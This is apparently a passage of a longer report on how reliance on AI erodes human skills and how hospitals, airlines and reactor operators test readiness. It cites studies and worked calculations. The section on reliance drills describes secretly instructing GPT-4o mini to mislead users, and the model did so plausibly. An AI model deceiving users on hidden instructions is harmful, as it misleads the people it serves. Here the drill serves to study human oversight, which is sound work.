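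A group of experts, all with a skill of 1, takes up AI only if b is above 1. Once everyone depends on AI, b must fall well below 1 before the group goes back to working alone. Someone who gives up AI starts with almost no skill, even if they are copying an expert who works alone, so they do poor work at first and may return to AI before relearning. In Lambiotte's main example, the group goes back only if b falls below 0.32, or below 0.49 if people relearn twice as fast. Between that threshold and 1, either way of working can last. If b is 0.6, a group of experts does work worth 1 and a group that has lost its skills does work worth 0.6, but the first people to give up AI are worse off until they relearn.

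A group tips into dependence more easily when skills fade faster, though neither threshold changes. With b at 0.6, the tipping point comes when about 71 per cent of the group uses AI if skills fade half as fast as people relearn them, and at about 48 per cent if skills fade twice as fast as people relearn them. These figures assume that skills have had time to adjust to how people work.

A temporary advantage can also have a lasting effect. Lambiotte raised b from 0.6 to 1.2, as a period of low prices might, and then returned it to 0.6. The group always went back to working mostly without AI when the increase lasted 15 units of time, but always stayed with AI when it lasted 17. If people reconsider their use of AI about once a week, 17 units is around four months.

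A group's average skill is a poor guide to whether it can return to working without AI. In simulations where 70 per cent of people used AI and average skill was 0.6, some groups returned to unaided work and others ended up with everyone using AI, depending on who had the skill. Skill counted about three times as much in people who still worked without AI as in AI users, because AI users' skill was fading. A hospital that counts how many of its doctors once learned to read scans could therefore overestimate its ability to manage without the software.

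Neither Huang and Vishnoi nor Lambiotte fitted their model to data on working operators. The models show how skill loss and reliance could reinforce each other, but not whether or how quickly this happens in a hospital. In both models, unused skill eventually falls to nothing, whereas the airline pilots in Casner's study still flew well by hand. Both models also assume that individuals decide how much to use AI. A hospital can require shifts without AI, retrain its doctors or hire new ones, so it need not end up at either extreme.

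### What AI has added in colonoscopy

The best evidence for the other side is a large experiment reported in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026), which covered 334,200 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals. The Veterans Health Administration gave AI detection devices to 42 randomly chosen facilities and used another 97 as controls. At the facilities with devices, the share of patients in whom doctors found adenomas rose from 50.7 per cent beforehand to 54.9 per cent afterwards, while at the control facilities it fell from 51.8 to 51.1 per cent.

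The two changes differ by 4.9 percentage points. A device was available for only 35,399 of the colonoscopies, so the difference amounts to about 1,700 extra patients in whom doctors found an adenoma.

Doctors with high and low detection rates improved by similar amounts, which surprised Dominitz, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. Among doctors whose detection rate had been below 40 per cent, 55 per cent reached that level after the devices arrived, compared with 20 per cent at the control facilities, so some might have improved anyway. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* pooled 48 earlier randomised trials with 38,986 patients and also found that several such systems raised detection, including the one the veterans' hospitals used.

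It is less clear how much patients benefit. The veterans' study found no significant difference in cancers detected and had no data on the size of the adenomas. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 1,356 participants at centres that already had high detection rates. The trial found a significant gain only in one exploratory subgroup, mostly from tiny adenomas.

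GI & Hepatology News' *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. In US health records, cancers that appeared between examinations were nearly half as common with AI as in earlier practice. But the analysis compared 2015–2019 with 2022–2025, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *AI-Assisted Colonoscopy Linked to Higher Adenoma Detection and Lower Interval CRC*, so other changes between the two periods could explain some or all of the difference.

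Dominitz and colleagues did not test how well doctors performed without the device, and they call its effect on skill "undetermined". But even if the six-point fall in the Polish study was real and entirely due to AI, the 4.9-point gain with AI on would outweigh it as long as doctors used AI in more than about 55 per cent of examinations. If the device were out of order one day in fifty, the detection rate would still be about 4.7 points higher overall. This calculation mixes figures from two countries with very different detection rates, but the margin is wide. For experienced endoscopists who nearly always have the device, the gain probably outweighs even the worst published estimate of the loss.

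This doesn't settle the matter for trainees. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) cites an editorial published with the study, which suggested that trainees could come to rely on the device and that it could hide their lack of skill until it was taken away. Dominitz compares the device to a car's blind-spot indicator. Drivers may come to depend on the indicator, but it may also prevent the accidents that their lost vigilance would have caused. The study's results helped persuade the Veterans Health Administration to buy devices for all its facilities, which will make it harder to find a control group for studying the long-term effect on skill.

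### Aviation's record under automation

Airlines have used automation for decades, and flying has become much safer. The airline association IATA (2026) reports one fatal accident for every 3.5 million flights from 2012 to 2016, and one for every 5.6 million from 2021 to 2025.

Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) compares jets by generation. Third-generation jets, introduced from 1980, have electronic displays and navigation computers. They averaged 0.14 fatal accidents per million flights over the past ten years. Fourth-generation jets, introduced from 1988, averaged 0.04. Their computers process the pilot's commands and can stop the pilot from exceeding safe limits, such as by raising the nose too far. Airbus reports that they have a 91 per cent lower rate of fatal accidents from loss of control. Fourth-generation jets made about 21 million flights in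 2025, so at the third-generation rate they would have had about two more fatal accidents a year.

These counts already include crashes in which pilots relied too much on automation or had lost the skill to fly without it. If automation explains the decline, its benefits have exceeded whatever harm it did to pilots' skills. Supporters of AI can fairly say that a few famous accidents, such as Air France 447, distract from this.

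It is harder to establish how much of the fall is due to automation. Airbus built the aircraft that made 79 per cent of fourth-generation flights, so it has an interest in the comparison, though it also credits regulation, training and safety culture. Newer jets may belong to better-run airlines, and accident rates vary widely between airlines. IATA's members had 0.72 accidents per million flights in 2025, compared with 3.09 for other airlines. The large fall in loss-of-control accidents, which the computers were meant to prevent, is better evidence of automation's effect than the overall rate.

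Airline pilots also keep training in simulators, so aviation's safety record reflects automation combined with regular practice. It is poor evidence of how safe an organisation would be if it installed AI and let practice lapse.

### Whether people and AI miss the same things

Another defence of AI is that it makes different mistakes from people. In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) criticises researchers for judging AI models unsafe for laboratories because the models identified fewer than 70 per cent of hazards. If a person misses 20 per cent of hazards, an AI system misses 30 per cent and their errors are independent, both miss only 6 per cent (0.2 × 0.3). If the person is tired and misses half, both miss 15 per cent. An AI system doesn't get tired, so even a mediocre one could help most when people are performing worst.

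Independence is a demanding assumption. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) describes it as an idealised setting in which neither the person nor the AI sees the other's output. An overseer usually does see the AI's output. Even when people don't see it, they may struggle with the same cases. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) considers independence plausible for easy cases, where people's mistakes are rare slips, but not where people and the AI share a systematic weakness, such as a flaw in certain images. A more general formula is

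chance that both are wrong = person's error rate × AI's error rate + covariance

where the covariance is positive if the two tend to be wrong on the same cases. The earlier figures from Shi and colleagues show how large it can be. Out of 1,000 questions, Claude Sonnet got about 347 wrong and unaided people got 375 wrong. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 130. They were both wrong on about 220, and when people saw Sonnet's suggestions, the figure rose to about 276. On easier questions, the overlap may be smaller.

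People may not realise how much their errors overlap with the AI's. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who treats the AI's agreement as independent confirmation when both have relied on much the same evidence. That person counts the shared evidence twice and becomes too confident.

AI can still help without independence. In Radpour's example, if the person acts on every hazard the AI flags, the pair does better than the person alone as long as the person misses fewer than two-thirds of the hazards the AI misses. So the person can over-rely on the AI considerably before the pair loses its advantage, although Radpour accepts that the most dangerous situation is when people defer uncritically to wrong output. The independence argument is therefore more convincing when the AI checks a person's finished work than when a person approves the AI's answer.

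### Whether a second machine is a better fallback

If people are unreliable overseers, an organisation could use another machine to catch the errors. A machine doesn't need practice to keep its skill, and a year of good performance by the main system doesn't lower its catch rate. It can also act in less than a second. The better system from the start of this section is wrong once in 5,000 cases, or twice in 10,000. A machine that catches 60 per cent of those errors would let through 0.8 per 10,000 cases, half as many as a person who catches 20 per cent. If both check and their misses are independent, 0.64 get through. If the person stops looking altogether, the figure rises only to 0.8.

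The computers that keep modern jets within safe limits are a successful example. The Volvo's automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off before the Tempe crash, might have been another. In both cases a simple action usually makes things safer, such as limiting how far the jet's nose can rise or braking the car.

Some office work has equally simple protections. A program that looks up every citation in a database of court cases would have exposed the invented ones in the Georgia divorce order, and a backup can restore customer records that an agent deletes. But citation software might not detect that a lawyer had misdescribed a real case, and no simple rule can find a bleed on a brain scan. A machine that checks tasks like these would need much the same judgement as the machine that does them.

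A second AI model used as a check might fail on the same cases as the first. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) studied teams of AI models, partly through a cooperative card game, and found that they tended to make the same mistakes about a teammate. Some cases were harder for all the models, and that alone would be expected to produce shared errors 3.8 to 11.2 times as often as if the models erred independently. At those multiples, if three models each missed one error in ten, all three would miss the same error about four to eleven times in a thousand, instead of once.

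A fallback can also depend on the same equipment as the main system. Air France 447 was a fourth-generation jet with computer protection against stalling, but it lost both that protection and the autopilot when its speed readings became unreliable. The pilots then had to prevent the stall themselves.

A second machine is the better choice when an error does harm within seconds, a simple rule can detect it and there is a safe automatic response. The second machine should use different sensors or methods from the main system. A person is more useful when the problem is unfamiliar, there is time to investigate it and the person still has the skill to do so.

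### When each side is right

Supporters of AI have the better case when unaided people make many mistakes, the AI is much more accurate and nearly always available, and its failures are limited or easy to notice. Colonoscopy by experienced doctors seems to meet these conditions, since a doctor whose device breaks down knows it is off and can postpone the examination or look more carefully.

The hidden risk is more likely to outweigh the gain where overseers used to catch nearly every error and the AI is only modestly better than the system it replaces. The danger grows if the remaining errors are severe, give no warning and affect many places at once, and if staff would need months to relearn the work. Scan-reading software could do more good than harm or the reverse, because it might save many patients in an ordinary year, then fail unnoticed in every hospital that switches to the same new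 scanner.

Even where AI clearly does more good than harm, it may be worth paying to reduce the harm. Suppose the better system handles 100,000 cases a year and makes 20 errors. If the people checking its work catch 20 per cent of them, 16 get through. If training raises that to 50 per cent, 10 get through. If the training costs $300,000 a year, preventing each of those six errors costs $50,000. That would be well worth paying to prevent a missed bleed, but far too much to prevent a badly formatted letter.

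To make this calculation, an organisation has to measure people's performance both with AI and without it. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose tracking unaided performance through regular "AI-off" tests, though they tried their measures only in a simulation. They also propose that organisations should not accept any decline in unaided ability in exchange for better performance with AI. That is too strict as a general rule, because it would count against using calculators. A hospital could reasonably let its doctors lose some manual skills if it has worked out how often they will need those skills and what happens to patients when they lack them.

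## Keeping skills that are seldom used

An organisation that wants staff to keep a skill they seldom use needs to know how fast that skill fades. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) pooled results from 53 articles about people who learned a task, stopped doing it and took a test later. It measured the loss in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's scores vary. After a loss of one standard deviation, the average person does about as well as someone who, straight after training, ranked 16th from the bottom in a group of 100.

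Skills faded more over longer gaps, though not smoothly. The average loss was 1.01 standard deviations within a week, 0.65 after one to three months and 1.27 after more than a year. The smaller loss in the middle may reflect the different tasks used in different experiments, and only three results covered more than a year. The paper's summary gives a loss of 1.4 for the longest gap, but its detailed results give 1.27. A loss of 1.4 means that the average person did worse than about 92 per cent of people had done straight after training. The paper's discussion understates this by describing it as performing at less than 92 per cent of the earlier level.

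Some kinds of skill faded much more than others.

| Comparison | Average loss, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Physical tasks / mental tasks | 0.75 / 1.15 |
| Tests of speed / tests of accuracy | 0.32 / 1.00 |
| Realistic tasks / artificial tasks | 0.93 / 0.98 |
| Test conditions like the training / unlike it | 0.94 / 2.07 |

The last comparison has the largest gap but rests on only four results from dissimilar conditions. Overseeing an AI system is mostly mental work in which accuracy matters, so it combines two features of the skills that faded most. In the 1971 study, the pilots who stopped flying for four months also kept their hand-eye skills better than their grasp of procedures.

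Researchers disagree about how much people's skill fades at checklists and other tasks with a fixed sequence. Arthur and colleagues found that it faded less than skill at continuous tasks such as tracking a target, but they suspected that the mix of experiments had distorted the result. A later analysis, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, found that skill at fixed-sequence tasks faded more.

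The largest recent analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), pooled 1,344 results on skills that involve physical movement. When people didn't use a skill, they lost half the accuracy they had gained from training in about six and a half months, and half the speed they had gained in about 13 months. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023), a dissertation on the same research, describes a study in which only 5 per cent of medical students could pass a first aid and life support test two years after certification.

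These averages are a weak basis for any one job's training schedule. In Tatel's analysis, the length of the gap explained only about 14 per cent of the real differences between results on accuracy. Most people in these experiments had also just learned the task, and a consultant with 20 years' practice probably forgets more slowly. Reading a scan is a perceptual skill. Arthur and colleagues did not set out to study such skills, and the later work on movement does not cover them.

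### How airlines keep pilots in practice

Airlines can give pilots practice on ordinary flights as well as in simulators. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reports in *Flightpath Management* (2022) that pilots usually fly by hand only during take-off and landing, and it advises airlines to encourage more hand-flying. It recommends that pilots at least sometimes hand-fly the whole departure and arrival, and potentially an entire flight. It also recommends that they practise with different combinations of the autopilot, automatic throttle and flight director switched off. Such practice might have helped the pilots in Casner's study, some of whom had trouble when the aircraft was only partly automated.

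The captain decides when hand flying is appropriate, based on the weather, the traffic, the time of day and the crew's experience. The FAA advises airlines against hand-flying quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless they have validated scientific evidence for the number. It also warns that some pilots on long-haul flights with extra crew may get little practice, so airlines need to give them regular time at the controls.

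The guidance is voluntary, but *Pilots*, in the US Code of Federal Regulations, requires airline pilots to practise in a simulator how to fly by hand after losing reliable airspeed readings and how to recover from a full stall and other dangerous positions. The Air France 447 co-pilots needed similar skills. The table combines these requirements with the rules in the FAA's *Proficiency checks*.

| Requirement | Captains | Other required pilots |
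|---|---|---|
| Proficiency check | Every 12 months | Every 24 months, or a training course built around realistic flights |
| Additional check or simulator training | Every 6 months | Every 12 months |
| Hand flying without reliable airspeed, and recovery from stalls | Every 24 months | Every 24 months |

The manoeuvres in a check include a take-off with a simulated engine failure. The check is given by an FAA official or a check pilot, someone the FAA has approved to evaluate other pilots and certify their skills (Federal Register, *Removal of Check Pilot Medical Certificate Requirement*, 2024). If a pilot fails a manoeuvre, the examiner may give extra training on the spot and let the pilot try again. A pilot who still fails can't fly for the airline until they pass.

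The FAA warns that pilots know many of the exercises in this kind of test well, so a good result may not reflect their skill at anything else. The agency recommends adding surprises, such as having the crew fly a visual approach by hand from 20 miles out, without the flight director, automatic throttle or guidance from air traffic control. It also reports that pilots' manual flying errors in abnormal situations often come from weak cognitive skills, so practice at moving the controls is not enough.

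The evidence that these measures work is mostly indirect. The FAA based its guidance on studies of accidents and incidents in which crews had managed the flight path badly, which are good evidence of a problem but do not test the remedy. A direct test would compare crews who train on this schedule with crews who don't, and no regulator could comfortably leave airline crews untrained for that purpose. Casner's pilots had trouble with radio beacons, which they no longer practised using, and this fits the idea that practice preserves skill. But the Air France co-pilots had done an exercise on unreliable airspeed within six months of their crash, so recent practice does not guarantee a good response in a real emergency.

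### How reactor operators requalify

Nuclear plant operators can't practise responding to a loss of coolant on a working reactor, so they depend more heavily on simulators. US regulators set requirements for simulator training and testing in a rule that took effect in 1987, according to the Federal Register (1994).

The current Code of Federal Regulations requires reactor operators to complete one requalification programme after another, each lasting no more than two years. The standard programme lists 27 exercises, and operators do those that apply to their plant's design. They do 12 every year, including starting up and shutting down the reactor and responding to a loss of coolant or electrical power. They do the other 15 every two years, and in one of these they practise responding to a fault in an automatic control system that affects the nuclear reaction. A plant may instead use a programme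 based on its own analysis of what operators need, if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approves.

Each operator takes an operating test every year and a written examination in each programme. Supervisors or training staff also watch how operators handle real or simulated emergencies. The programme must offer faster retraining to anyone whose results show a clear need, and the Commission can bar operators who fail from returning to licensed work until they have had more training. Any simulator must have controls that closely resemble the plant's.

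To stay current, operators must also work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts every three months. Anyone who falls short must work 40 hours under supervision, including a full tour of the plant, before taking charge again. An equivalent rule might have stopped the invented hospital from relying on a consultant who had not read a scan unaided for over a year.

These rules are strict, but that doesn't show they work. In Jamieson and Skraaning's simulator study, crews handled a stuck valve no worse with more automation, which is encouraging. But every crew was licensed, so the study can't separate the effect of requalification from that of experience, selection or good plant design.

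### Practising without AI in medicine and office work

Practising without AI is the simplest measure to copy from aviation. A hospital might switch off its AI software one day a month, or an accounting firm might have staff prepare one set of accounts without AI each quarter. OHS Online's *The Hidden Safety Risk of AI*, a 2026 opinion article in a workplace safety magazine, recommends rehearsing without AI and with incomplete data, but cites no trial showing that this helps.

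In Volz's flight-planning experiment, students who alternated between planning by hand and by computer lost less skill than those who used only the computer, which modestly supports regular unaided work. Evidence from colonoscopy is less consistent. Doctors who worked sometimes with AI and sometimes without it got worse at unaided examinations in Poland but not in Japan. Neither colonoscopy study compared AI-free sessions with continuous use of AI, so they can't show how many sessions would be enough.

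Another approach is to have people record their own judgement before they see the AI's. A radiologist, for example, reads the scan, writes down her answer and only then opens the software's result. She practises the whole skill, and the patient still benefits from the AI. The hospital also gains a record of how often she was right when the software was wrong.

Having doctors read scans unaided takes time, but a hospital need not do it for every scan. Suppose it handles 20,000 scans a year and each unaided reading adds three minutes. Doing this for every scan would take 1,000 hours a year, while doing it for one in ten would take 100. If ten doctors shared those 2,000 scans equally, each would read 200 a year, or about four a week. The hospital should choose the scans at random, because doctors who choose for themselves may pick the easy ones.

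Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer may still not improve a doctor's final decision. The doctor might make a careless guess, knowing the AI's answer is about to appear, or abandon a correct answer when the software disagrees. Sánchez proposes that doctors form their own view first, treat the AI's output as one piece of evidence and investigate any disagreement. He offers this as a suggestion for good practice and does not estimate its effect. He also cites a trial in which doctors who had been taught about AI were still misled by its wrong advice, so a course on AI's limits may not replace practice.

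Medical teachers are trying similar methods with students. In *Could using AI erode a doctor's ability to think?*, an article from the Association of American Medical Colleges, one professor describes guidance that students should use their own brains before they check AI. Another sometimes has her students solve problems with their laptops closed. The article does not report whether students taught this way later do better.

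Some teachers might go further and keep AI away from trainees until they are competent without it. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, engineers who learned without AI scored higher on a quiz, but the endoscopists in Orzeszko's study did better after training with it.

If the difference depends on how much of the work the AI leaves for the learner, a sensible policy might delay AI that writes the whole program or report, but allow AI that points something out and leaves the trainee to judge it. Trainees could then earn access to the delayed AI one task at a time, by passing an unaided test. This is a reasonable guess from two short or small studies, and an organisation that adopts it should compare its trainees' results with those of trainees who had AI from the start.

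### What practice costs

AI-free sessions can harm the people they serve, although OHS Online describes its recommendations as costing very little. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of breast screening with 105,934 participants, in which doctors found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 with the standard method of two readers. If a clinic screened 10,000 women a year and went without AI for one in ten, it would find one or two fewer cancers at screening each year. If only one reader checked those women's scans, the clinic might miss more. The trial did not measure whether finding the extra cancers saved lives, so the harm is uncertain, but patients would have reason to object.

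How much patients lose when doctors practise without AI also varies greatly by task. In a colonoscopy trial that Sánchez describes, AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma by 14 percentage points, nearly three times the gain at the US veterans' hospitals. A day of 20 examinations without AI might therefore leave adenomas undetected in one to three patients. In a trial of difficult diagnoses, by contrast, doctors scored 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 scored 92 per cent by itself but hardly improved the doctors' scores, so patients would have lost little from a session without it. Newer models may help doctors more, and patients would then lose more when doctors practise without them.

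Practice also takes paid time, and each extra session tends to add less. Suppose staff return to full skill at every session and then lose accuracy at the average rate Tatel found. A failure could come at any time, so on average it would happen halfway between two sessions.

| Time between sessions | Average time since practice | Average loss, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 12 months | 1.18 |
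| 12 months | 6 months | 0.72 |
| 6 months | 3 months | 0.48 |

Going from one session every two years to one a year reduces skill loss by 0.46 standard deviations, while going to two a year reduces it by only a further 0.24. The real figures for an experienced doctor or lawyer will differ, perhaps by a lot. An organisation can find its own figures by testing people just before each session, and it can lengthen the gap between sessions if they still do well.

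### What simulation can replace

Simulation lets people use their skills without putting patients at risk. A radiologist can practise on old scans with known outcomes, a lawyer on a closed case and an engineer on a copy of the company's systems. They learn at once whether they were right, which often doesn't happen at work.

Training can also provide cases that are too rare to learn from in ordinary work. Suppose the hospital's software gets one scan in 1,000 wrong. A doctor who reads 200 scans a year on AI-free days would see one of these errors about once every five years. A trainer could show the doctor ten of them in an afternoon.

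Arthur and colleagues cite research suggesting that a simulator's appearance matters much less than whether the trainee has to perform as the job requires. So old scans on the hospital's usual screens may be good enough for practice in reading them. But to rehearse the emergency at the invented hospital, the junior doctor would also have to phone a consultant at night and persuade her that the software is wrong.

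Simulation is less effective against lost attention. A doctor might see ten errors in an afternoon of simulation but only one in a month of real work, and she will probably look harder than usual when she knows she is practising. Hospitals can partly address this with reliance drills, which show people deliberately wrong AI advice. Simulations based on old cases may also omit new dangers, such as images from a new scanner.

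For most skills, training people in simulations and also having them judge a sample of real cases before they see the AI's answer seems better than switching the AI off for real patients. Simulations let them practise handling rare failures, and the sample shows how they work on an ordinary day. Sessions entirely without AI make more sense where mistakes are easy to reverse, as with a draft report that someone will check again, or where the AI helps little.

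### Which skills to keep

Nobody can practise every skill. Robert Wachter, a professor of medicine quoted by AAMCNews, no longer knows how to read a map and thinks that is fine. Whether he is right depends on how severe a failure would be, how much time he would have to respond, and whether anything else could prevent the harm. The table applies those questions to map reading and to reading scans at the invented hospital.

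| Question | Recognising a large bleed on a scan | Reading a paper map on the way to work |
|---|---|---|
| How severe would a failure be? | The patient could die. | The driver would be late. |
| How much time is there? | Two hours, far too little to relearn the skill. | Enough to stop and ask the way. |
| Is there another fallback? | Not a dependable one. The consultant is out of practice, and a second AI model might miss the same bleed. | Yes. There are road signs, other phones and other people. |
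| Decision | Keep it and practise it. | Let it go. |

The answers depend on the job as well as the skill. If an ambulance driver gets lost, a patient could die within minutes. Even so, the ambulance service might do better to install a second navigation device, with its own maps and power supply, than to drill every driver in map reading. It would have to test that device regularly, because an untested backup can fail without anyone noticing, much as a skill can fade.

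If the harm would be severe but slow to arrive, a few specialists may be enough. A company that could work from paper for a week while it repairs its payroll software needs only one or two people who can calculate tax by hand, or a contract with a firm that does.

The hospital could also have its own doctors maintain only part of the skill. If it paid radiologists elsewhere to read difficult scans within 20 minutes, its own doctors would no longer need to interpret every detail. They would still need to notice when a scan marked clear looked wrong, because otherwise they would never ask the radiologists to read it. The pilots Volz interviewed made a similar distinction between exact calculation and a rough estimate.

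Not everyone has to keep the skill. There are 168 hours in a week, so a hospital that wants one practised doctor on duty at all times needs at least five who work 35 hours each, and probably six to cover holidays and illness. If it has 20 radiologists, training six of them intensively would cost less than a third as much as training them all. It would then have to put one of the six on every shift and have that doctor look at the scans marked clear.

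## Testing whether operators are ready, and who must see to it

An organisation that pays for practice still has to check whether the practice worked. On ordinary days, the invented hospital sees only how well its doctors and software perform together, and a good result may be due entirely to the software.

### Why routine results cannot show readiness

Even careful records of unaided work take a long time to reveal a decline. In the Polish colonoscopy study, the unaided detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. Statisticians usually plan a study so that it has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real change, and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The number of procedures needed in each period is then

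n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for 5 and 80 per cent. With rates of 0.284 and 0.224, n is about 820.

The Polish doctors averaged about 42 unaided colonoscopies each in the three months before they had AI. At that pace, a doctor would find adenomas in about 12 patients every three months at the old detection rate and about nine at the new one. Chance alone typically changes the count by about four from one three-month period to the next, so nobody could detect the fall by comparing two such periods. Detecting it in one doctor's results would take nearly five years of data from before the fall and nearly five from after it.

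A hospital can pool its doctors' results and reach 820 much sooner, but the average may then hide one doctor who has declined badly.

Records of the software's errors are even less useful, because errors are so rare. If the software gets one scan in 1,000 wrong, a doctor who reads 2,000 scans a year will meet about two errors. A doctor who catches 90 per cent of errors would catch both of them 81 per cent of the time, but a doctor who catches only 40 per cent would still catch both 16 per cent of the time. With ten errors, the difference is much clearer. The better doctor would catch at least eight of them 93 per cent of the time, and the worse one only about 1 per cent of the time. Ten real errors would take about five years to appear, which is too long to wait, but the hospital can plant errors for the doctor to find.

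### Reliance drills

Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, proposed that organisations give staff deliberately wrong AI advice to see whether they reject it. They compare these drills to the fake scam emails that companies send to test their employees. One of their examples is a clinic where AI drafts doctors' replies to patients. A drill there might go as follows:

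1. The organisers choose a mistake that could harm a patient but isn't obvious.
2. They set up the email system so that it can't send the altered reply.
3. In about one draft in a thousand, a hidden instruction makes the AI model include the mistake.
4. If the doctor tries to send the draft, the system blocks it and alerts the organisers.
5. The organisers tell the doctor what happened, check that no patient came to harm and discuss what to learn from it.

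Wrong advice is easy to produce. When Hunter and colleagues secretly instructed GPT-4o mini to mislead the user, the model matched a heart sound to the wrong disease and gave a plausible explanation. Without the instruction, it usually answered correctly.

Real patients need further protection. Hunter and colleagues suggest that managers schedule drills so they don't coincide with emergencies, and that some doctors be able to suspend a drill. Where a mistake could be catastrophic, as in the control of nuclear weapons, they would allow drills only in a separate training environment. The invented hospital could avoid giving wrong advice about a real patient by adding an old scan with a known bleed to the night's list, under a made-up name, and having the software mark it clear.

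A failed drill can be hard to interpret. Hunter and colleagues call people over-reliant only if they follow AI advice on a problem they would have solved better alone. A doctor who would have missed the bleed without the software too has failed the drill for lack of skill, and telling her to trust the software less won't help. To distinguish over-reliance from lack of skill, the hospital would also have to test her on similar scans without the software.

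One failure is also weak evidence about one person. A doctor who catches 90 per cent of errors will still miss about one planted error in ten. If ten such doctors each face one drill, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one fails. If one draft in a thousand contains a planted error, a doctor who approves 5,000 drafts a year would face only five drills. Fifty doctors would face 250 between them, enough to estimate a catch rate of about 90 per cent to within four percentage points. Drills are therefore better for judging a department than its individual members.

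Staff may object to working for an employer who could trick them at any moment. Hunter and colleagues accept that drills could make people anxious or too sceptical of good advice, or drive them to AI tools that their employer doesn't monitor. They recommend starting with a simple warning, and changing the whole workplace if many people fail. Mitchell and colleagues, who also propose planting errors, warn that this is a form of surveillance and that employers could use the results to rate staff. A doctor who sees a real error may also assume it is a drill and not act quickly. Staff therefore need a firm rule to treat every error as real until an organiser tells them otherwise.

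Hunter and colleagues outline a trial of whether drills reduce over-reliance but report no results. At least 150 medical students would answer questions for an hour, some with no AI, some with AI, and some with AI plus one or two planted errors and feedback. Even a good result would not show whether the benefit lasts for months.

### False threats in airport X-rays

Airports have tested screeners with planted threats during everyday work for more than two decades. With threat image projection, an X-ray machine adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's real bag. A screener who spots it and raises the alarm sees a message that the threat was false, then checks the bag again without it. The machine also displays a message if the screener misses the threat. Only the image changes, so the test puts no passenger at risk.

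In 2005 the psychologists Franziska Hofer and Adrian Schwaninger studied whether airports could use the results to assess individual screeners. They recommended pooling enough results for a sound statistical analysis and using a large, representative collection of threats. They also advised airports to allow for how hard each threat is to spot, since a knife is harder to see at an odd angle in a crowded bag.

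The evidence that projection helps screeners catch real threats is indirect, because too few bombs reach airports for anyone to compare catch rates. The best support comes from laboratory work that Jeremy Wolfe's team reported in 2007. After a series of short practice sessions with many targets and immediate feedback, people missed fewer targets, even when they went back to searches with few targets and no feedback. Several other attempts to stop people missing rare targets had failed.

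This supports bursts of practice more than a few false threats spread out over time. If one bag in a hundred contained a projected weapon, targets would be as rare as they were when people in Wolfe's earlier experiment missed 30 per cent of them.

Projection can also overstate screeners' skill. They may learn to recognise the images in the collection, or notice that a projected gun doesn't quite blend into the bag. A good score is then weak evidence that they would spot a new kind of bomb. The test also ends when the screener presses a button, so it doesn't cover what must happen after someone notices a real threat.

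### Running for 72 hours without AI

Some writers on AI safety propose a test of the whole institution, which would have to show that it could run for 72 hours without AI, under stress. The exercise has four steps:

1. Managers decide in advance what would trigger a shutdown of the AI, and which person on duty can order it.
2. That person switches the AI off, while separate safety equipment, such as a chemical plant's emergency shutdown, stays on.
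3. Observers record how long staff take to get the work under control, how many errors they make and how much work piles up.
4. When the AI returns, it at first only gives advice, and staff compare its decisions with their own.

An exercise like this can expose problems unrelated to any one person's skill. Suppose an insurer's AI handles 1,000 claims a day and its staff can handle 300 by hand. After 72 hours without the AI, 2,100 claims are waiting, and the insurer learns that it needs a rule for which claims to handle first. At the invented hospital, doctors would read about 164 scans in 72 hours. If reading unaided adds three minutes to each scan, they need about eight more hours between them, which a hospital could probably find.

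A hospital would also have to protect patients during the exercise. It could keep the software running but show the results only to a supervisor, who would step in if the software flagged a bleed that the doctors had missed.

Everyone knows the AI is off, so the exercise can't test whether they would notice it going wrong. Managers who know the date may also put their best people on duty and postpone difficult work. The 72-hour length is arbitrary too, since a payroll office might cope for a week, while a chemical plant could get into trouble within half an hour.

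| Test | What it measures | What it leaves out | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance drill | The share of planted AI errors that staff reject | Errors unlike the planted ones | Staff check harder when they think a drill is due. |
| Threat image projection | The share of false threats that screeners spot | What they do after raising the alarm | Screeners learn what the false images look like. |
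| 72-hour exercise | Whether essential work can go on without AI | Whether staff notice errors while the AI is running | Managers prepare for the date. |

Test results can still be accurate when staff expect a test. If staff know that drills happen all year but never know when, they may check more carefully every day, and the measured catch rate will fairly reflect their work. The rate becomes misleading if the drills stop or always come in the same week each year.

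None of these tests, as usually described, covers the whole takeover. The hospital could fill that gap by letting a drill continue after the junior doctor notices the bleed. The doctor would phone the consultant and persuade her, then call the surgical team, whose leader would know about the drill and stop it there. The hospital could then replace the estimated times on its debt card with measured ones.

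### What developers and employers could change

Tests show who is unready, but not how to keep people ready while they supervise AI all day. Mitchell and colleagues propose changing how AI agents are designed and how the work is organised.

They want developers to make users think at the moments that matter most. An agent could have the user record a decision before it shows its own recommendation. Before a risky step, it could ask what evidence would change the user's mind, or refuse to continue until the user has explicitly verified the step. It could also offer several options instead of one to accept or reject.

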